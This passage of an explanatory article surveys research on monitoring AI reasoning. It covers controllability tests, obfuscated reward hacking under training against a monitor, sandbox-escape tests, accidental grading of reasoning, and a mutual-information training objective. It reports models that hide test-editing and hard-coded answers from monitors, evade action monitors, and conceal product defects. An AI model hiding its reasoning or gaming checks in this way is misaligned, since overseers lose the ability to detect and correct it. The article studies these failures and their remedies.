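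Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is consistent with either a small amount of looping or none. The imaginary 60-layer model above would also fall within a factor of two, since its three passes make it 1.67 times as deep. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, declined to confirm or deny the reporting.

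Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds the drop too large for intelligence alone to explain and lists other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the reasoning text and pretraining data that now contains many discussions of how developers monitor models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

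### Controlling what the reasoning contains

A model that can solve a problem without writing out certain steps (no-CoT capability) also needs CoT controllability to leave them out on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

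The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued to do so. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score only slightly. Prompts optimized for some kinds of instruction transferred poorly to others.

OpenAI considered these low scores good news, because a model that can't keep a keyword out of its reasoning probably can't hide a plan there either. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-3, trained on mathematics, controllability dropped more than tenfold during training.

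Six months later, Astra broke the pattern. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system-card results for reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Holding the length roughly constant matters because a model that writes less has fewer chances to slip, and would look more controllable for that reason alone. The right-hand column converts each score into a rate of slips, assuming slips occur at random and every text is 1,000 tokens long.

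| Model | Reasoning texts that complied | Implied slips per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 0.5 |

Under the same assumption, Astra would comply throughout a 10,000-token text less than 1% of the time. Real slips are probably less random than this, but the calculation shows why compliance is harder to sustain in longer texts. Similarly, when the AI Security Institute asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

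Korbak, who worked on the March study, reported after Astra's release that controllability had risen during its reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. OpenAI's November study also found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The OLMo model practised only mathematics, where following an instruction about lowercase letters is not rewarded. Pachocki says that newer reasoning models train in more complex environments, where their reasoning blends with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and a model that learns to control its messages may also learn to control its reasoning.

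Model-generated data could have a similar effect. Text written by a chat model usually follows instructions throughout, and a model that imitates enough of it may come to treat its own reasoning as text that should follow instructions too. Korbak also found that controllability and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated across several generations of models, which makes sense if a model can more easily avoid mentioning a step it doesn't need to write down.

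Astra doesn't seem able to make its reasoning clearer, though in principle a model with more control could. When OpenAI prompted it to be easier to monitor, monitors did not catch more of its cheating.

### Why the December 2025 results were more reassuring

A year before the AI Security Institute's warning, OpenAI had found little sign that reinforcement learning was making reasoning less useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability directly, by testing whether another model could detect particular facts about a model's behaviour. It used 13 evaluations of three types:

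- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solution paths, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can tell which path the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests.

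The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the real cases but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

OpenAI tracked this monitorability score over two of its large reinforcement learning runs. The score rose in the early steps and then changed little. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning also worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers. The researchers cautioned that they had only two data points and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

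These results don't contradict the November study, partly because the two studies compare different things. Each of the two runs followed one base model through reinforcement learning. Pretraining was already finished, so any loss caused by better pretraining would have affected every point on the curve equally and gone unnoticed. The November study also examined pretraining and architecture. Controllability can also rise without any change in monitorability, as long as the model has no instruction or other reason to use that control.

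Astra scored lower than its predecessors on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, even when nobody prompted it to hide anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the drop to Astra writing fewer reasoning tokens, and notes that monitorability stayed almost perfect on some of the tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other researchers can apply the same measure to open models, including looped ones.

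*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) is the technical report behind the AI Security Institute's warning. It concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

Both proxies can still exaggerate the loss. A no-CoT test measures what a model can do without writing out its steps, but the same model may write out every step when it is allowed to. However, Yu and colleagues found that reasoning lost its influence on many tasks that small models could learn to do directly, so the ability to skip steps can turn into a habit. Controllability tests include an instruction about what to leave out, and the institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use without one.

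Monitoring actions can make up for part of the loss. The institute told models to escape simulated sandboxes, which are meant to restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

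### Smaller models that reason for longer

Developers can regain some monitorability by choosing a different model. For the December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied about a hundredfold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes, and compared equally capable models.

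A smaller model that reasons for longer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly, with about the same capability. The smaller model was easier to monitor because it had to write out more of its work. This fits the study's general finding that longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor.

The drawback is the cost of running the smaller model. If the cost of a token is proportional to a model's size, a model one-tenth as large that writes 20 times as many tokens costs twice as much to run. With the same money, a developer could let the large model reason for longer and usually get slightly better answers. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". This comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter more than money to someone using the model interactively.

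OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The tests also covered the same subjects as the training. Smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar tasks, and extra writing won't help them with problems beyond their ability.

Another option is to ask the model about its answer afterwards. OpenAI left the original reasoning in place and added questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. Follow-up questions require extra computation only for the answers someone wants to inspect. However, if the model did a step internally the first time, its later account of that step may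 be a reconstruction.

Looped models with an adjustable number of passes may offer a similar choice within a single model. Thinking Machines' research version wrote more when it made fewer passes, so a developer could use fewer passes for sensitive work. The reasoning would then be longer and more expensive, and the model would probably lose some ability.

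## Training that keeps the reasoning informative, and how it can backfire

A developer who doesn't want to switch to a smaller model can try to train the large one to reason more openly. The obvious method is to have another model grade the chain of thought and reward text that looks clear and honest. But the grader is given only the text, so a model that writes out a plan to cheat can get a better grade either by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, and leaving it out is often easier.

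Suppose a model must repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model gets 1 point for passing, and a monitor subtracts 1 point if the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, such as editing the tests. Cheating openly therefore earns nothing. If honest repairs succeed one time in ten, an honest attempt earns 0.1 points on average, while cheating without revealing it in the reasoning earns 1 point every time. Once the model happens to cheat this way, GRPO will strongly reinforce the behavior. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to score well, as this model does, is called reward hacking.

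### Training against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI tried this. It first shows that reading the reasoning helps catch cheating. While one of OpenAI's most advanced models was training on coding tasks, it learned two hacks that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception to skip the tests. A monitor based on the weaker model GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given its chain of thought.

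The researchers then trained a less advanced model on tasks that made cheating easy. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When rewarded only for passing, the model cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about cheating in its reasoning, and a monitor that read only that reasoning caught nearly all the cheating.

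Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward helped at first. The model became more capable and cheated no more than the model trained without the monitor. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway, which the researchers call obfuscated reward hacking. A legibility score would not reveal the problem, because such reasoning can be easy to follow.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models end up somewhat less capable or more expensive. They also explain why developers will be tempted to apply it. If users can see the reasoning, for example, it has to comply with the company's content policies, and training it to comply may teach the model to hide harmful intentions. Showing users a summary written by another model avoids the need for that training.

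### Google's small training run

Google has since reported a similar effect in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report for that model, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common.

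If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had made the thoughts invisible during training. The likely cause is therefore the pressure on the reasoning text rather than reinforcement learning in general, though the evidence is a comparison of only two small runs.

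### Rewarding outputs alone

Baker and colleagues' advice suggests a compromise in which a monitor grades the model's outputs without seeing its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, shows that this can also produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour, and gives two mechanisms.

The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and start making its reasoning look safe too.

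The other comes from spreading the reward over the whole attempt. Each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain frank reasoning and half contain bland reasoning, and the output looks safe after 40% of the frank ones and 80% of the bland ones. If safe-looking outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO gives bland reasoning an average advantage of +0.41 and frank reasoning −0.41, although the grader never reads the reasoning. This does harm if the outputs look safer to the grader without being safer.

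The paper introduces a countermeasure for each mechanism. These countermeasures improved the balance between monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. A related study by Hadida and colleagues found that this kind of obfuscation can carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

A model rewarded for right answers can also leave the real reason for an answer out of its written reasoning. According to *Do models say what they learn?*, the model in the loan experiment rarely mentioned the attributes, such as nationality or gender, that decided its answers.

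A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, can limit language drift but may also make the reasoning less informative. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a 2026 study in which Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute trained open models on coding tasks and found that KL penalties caused unfaithful reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the penalty keeps the reasoning close to that of a model that did not plan to cheat, while the reward still favours cheating.

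### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Developers can put pressure on the reasoning without intending to. OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, scanned earlier runs with it, and found that some models grading outputs during reinforcement learning had also been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

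OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, which saw a draft of the investigation and reviewed it, describes the main evidence:

- Graders that saw the reasoning and graders that didn't agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
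- OpenAI ran experiments that graded the reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the pressure did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those. The grader would penalize only 15 of every million attempts, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. Its monitorability score would stay the same, because the rest of its reasoning would not change.

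The reviewer considers this kind of outcome plausible but unlikely, with perhaps a 3% chance. Monitors would probably still catch the model's harmful actions. The larger problem would be that researchers missed a sign that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit those goals.

How much pressure reached the model also depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. The review's hypothetical figure is ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grades in the affected 1.5% of training, those grades would cover 1.5 billion tokens. That is more tokens than in the longest run that rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for illegible text, and the graders' agreement rates are too imprecise to rule out a change of that size.

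Redwood Research also warns against focusing only on this kind of mistake, because effects that spread from rewards on outputs, or from fine-tuning on earlier models' text, could easily do more damage. A commenter on the review adds that fine-tuning on reasoning may teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, whichever model wrote the examples.

### Rewarding information instead of appearance

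All of these problems involve a reward for how something looks to a grader. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to do without a grader by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable.

The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they sample a group of attempts at the same prompt x, as GRPO already does. If attempt i has reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, its reward is:

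r = {ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln[average over the group's reasoning texts zₖ of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]} ÷ length of oᵢ

P is the probability the model itself gives to the output. The reward is positive if the output is more likely after its own reasoning than after a typical reasoning text from the group.

In one of their test problems, the model must write a program that converts degrees to radians, and it sees the expected results for 90 and 60 degrees. It can cheat by storing those two results. The table shows three attempts by an imaginary model that often writes down the formula and then cheats. The table leaves out the division by length to keep the arithmetic simple.

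| Attempt | Reasoning | Program | Probability after its own reasoning | Average probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return the stored results for 90 and 60. | Stored results | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Multiply by π and divide by 180. | Formula | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.29 |
| 3 | Multiply by π and divide by 180. | Stored results | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.15 |

Attempt 3 loses because its reasoning suggests a different program from the one that follows. Attempt 1 gains even though it cheats, because its reasoning includes the plan to cheat. The method needs no labels for good and bad behaviour and uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance what misbehaviour to look for.

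To make the method more robust, the software caps the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile. The model then earns no extra reward for making its most informative reasoning even more informative, so training concentrates on the least informative texts.

The second addition discourages private codes. A model could write "good morning" before every program with stored results and "good evening" before every program without them. This would raise the mutual information, but no reader would know what the greetings meant. The method therefore penalizes the trained model when the outputs that follow a given reasoning text differ from those the starting model would produce after the same text. The model is then less likely to give an old phrase a new meaning, though it still could.

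Training can then make a model easier to monitor in two ways. The model may keep its strategy and reveal it, or it may switch to a different strategy that it describes openly. The objective rewards both equally.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative for three different reasons.

| Cause of the damage | Model | Measure | Before | After |
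|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on length | GPT-OSS-120B | Share of lost monitorability recovered | 0% | 56% |
| Training against a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of hacks a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Reading documents about monitoring | GPT-OSS-120B | Share of lies a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model had learned to compress its reasoning. A language model rated the text for legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings. On graduate-level science questions, the first model recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of its token savings. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%. The original loss was also small, about a third of a point on the science questions, and simply rewarding longer reasoning worked nearly as well here.

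The second model had learned to pass the tests it could see while hiding its cheating from a monitor. Training cut its hacks from 86% of attempts to 27% and raised fully correct programs from 11% to 49%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, but undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. The monitor wrongly flagged 3.9% of attempts without hacks, up from 2.9%. Rewarding length alone produced reasoning of similar length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks.

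On the radians problem, the damaged model stated the formula but then hard-coded the two results. After training, one version wrote that it would handle only 90 and 60 degrees, and did so, while another solved the problem properly. But some cheating stayed hidden. When asked for the smallest number in a list, one trained model described a general solution but wrote a program that checked for the two test lists.

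The researchers also gave the damaged model the trained models' reasoning and had it write the programs. It got 48% of them right, compared with 12% after its own reasoning. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the reasoning text, which is good evidence that the model was using what it wrote.

The third model played a customer-support agent for a fictional company. Haskins and colleagues designed documents that taught it to conceal product defects, and others that described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. It learned to hide its reasons without being trained against a monitor. After the new training, it denied known defects in 25% of the relevant cases, down from 56%, and admitted them in 75%, up from 17%. Its reasoning stayed about the same length.

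Without the penalty against private codes, this model no longer lied at all on the test. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which here was deceptive. On the science questions, however, leaving out the penalty reduced the compressed model's accuracy from 47% to 27% and made its reasoning almost four times as long.

### Effects on accuracy and on undamaged models

The full method did not consistently reduce accuracy. These results are for GPT-OSS-120B, using the looser of the two limits the researchers tried on how much its outputs could change.

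| Version | Graduate-level science | MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, trained for monitorability | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then trained for monitorability | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The compressed model improved on all three tests but did not return to its original accuracy. The method also requires more computation. With 16 attempts in a group, the software has to score each of the 16 outputs after each of the 16 reasoning texts, or 256 combinations. This would take a lot of computation for agents that take many steps.

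Undamaged models also became easier to monitor. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on harmful requests and had a monitor predict from part of the reasoning whether the response would be safe. On one set, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64% to 75%, although the reasoning became shorter. The model also gave fewer unsafe responses on that set. On another set, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, but balanced accuracy still rose from 65% to 70%.

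A model could game the objective by stating its answer early in the reasoning. The researchers removed the copied answers they detected, and the gains hardly changed. Training might also have taught the model to manage what its reasoning reveals, so they tested controllability, or how often the model follows instructions about its reasoning. Corrected for length, the compressed model's rate was 6.1% before this training and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on the limit.

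The objective rewards reasoning that predicts what a model will do, even if it doesn't explain why. In the earlier example of the professor's note, "Option B matches the dates in the passage" predicts answer B very well but still conceals the note. The coding and customer-support models did show signs of greater faithfulness, since their reasoning influenced the output more and agreed with it more often. The reasoning's influence did not increase on the harmful requests.

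Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a deliberate attempt to evade monitors, especially as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Their method also doesn't directly address text that is informative but hard to read.

### What each remedy protects

The table compares this method with the other remedies.

| Remedy | What it protects | Cost | Largest model tested |
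|---|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | Legibility, for readers of one language | Slightly worse at coding | 7 billion parameters in the ablation, though DeepSeek also used it for R1 |
| Game with a small verifier | Legibility of solutions | About 20 points of accuracy | GPT-4 family |
| Separate translator | Legibility of the translation only | Almost no accuracy, but a second model to train and run | 7 billion parameters |
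| Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning | Monitorability, against one source of damage | The early gains from training against a monitor | Google's small run |
| Smaller model that reasons for longer | Monitorability | More computation, or slightly worse answers | A family of OpenAI models |
| Mutual-information objective | Monitorability, with some evidence of better faithfulness | No consistent loss of accuracy, but extra scoring | 120 billion parameters |

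The remedies for legibility and monitorability address different failures, so a developer may need both. A language-consistency reward would not have exposed the stored test results, because the reasoning that hid them was already in plain English. The mutual-information objective would let a model keep using a word like "watchers" in an unusual sense, as long as the word predicted what the model did next.
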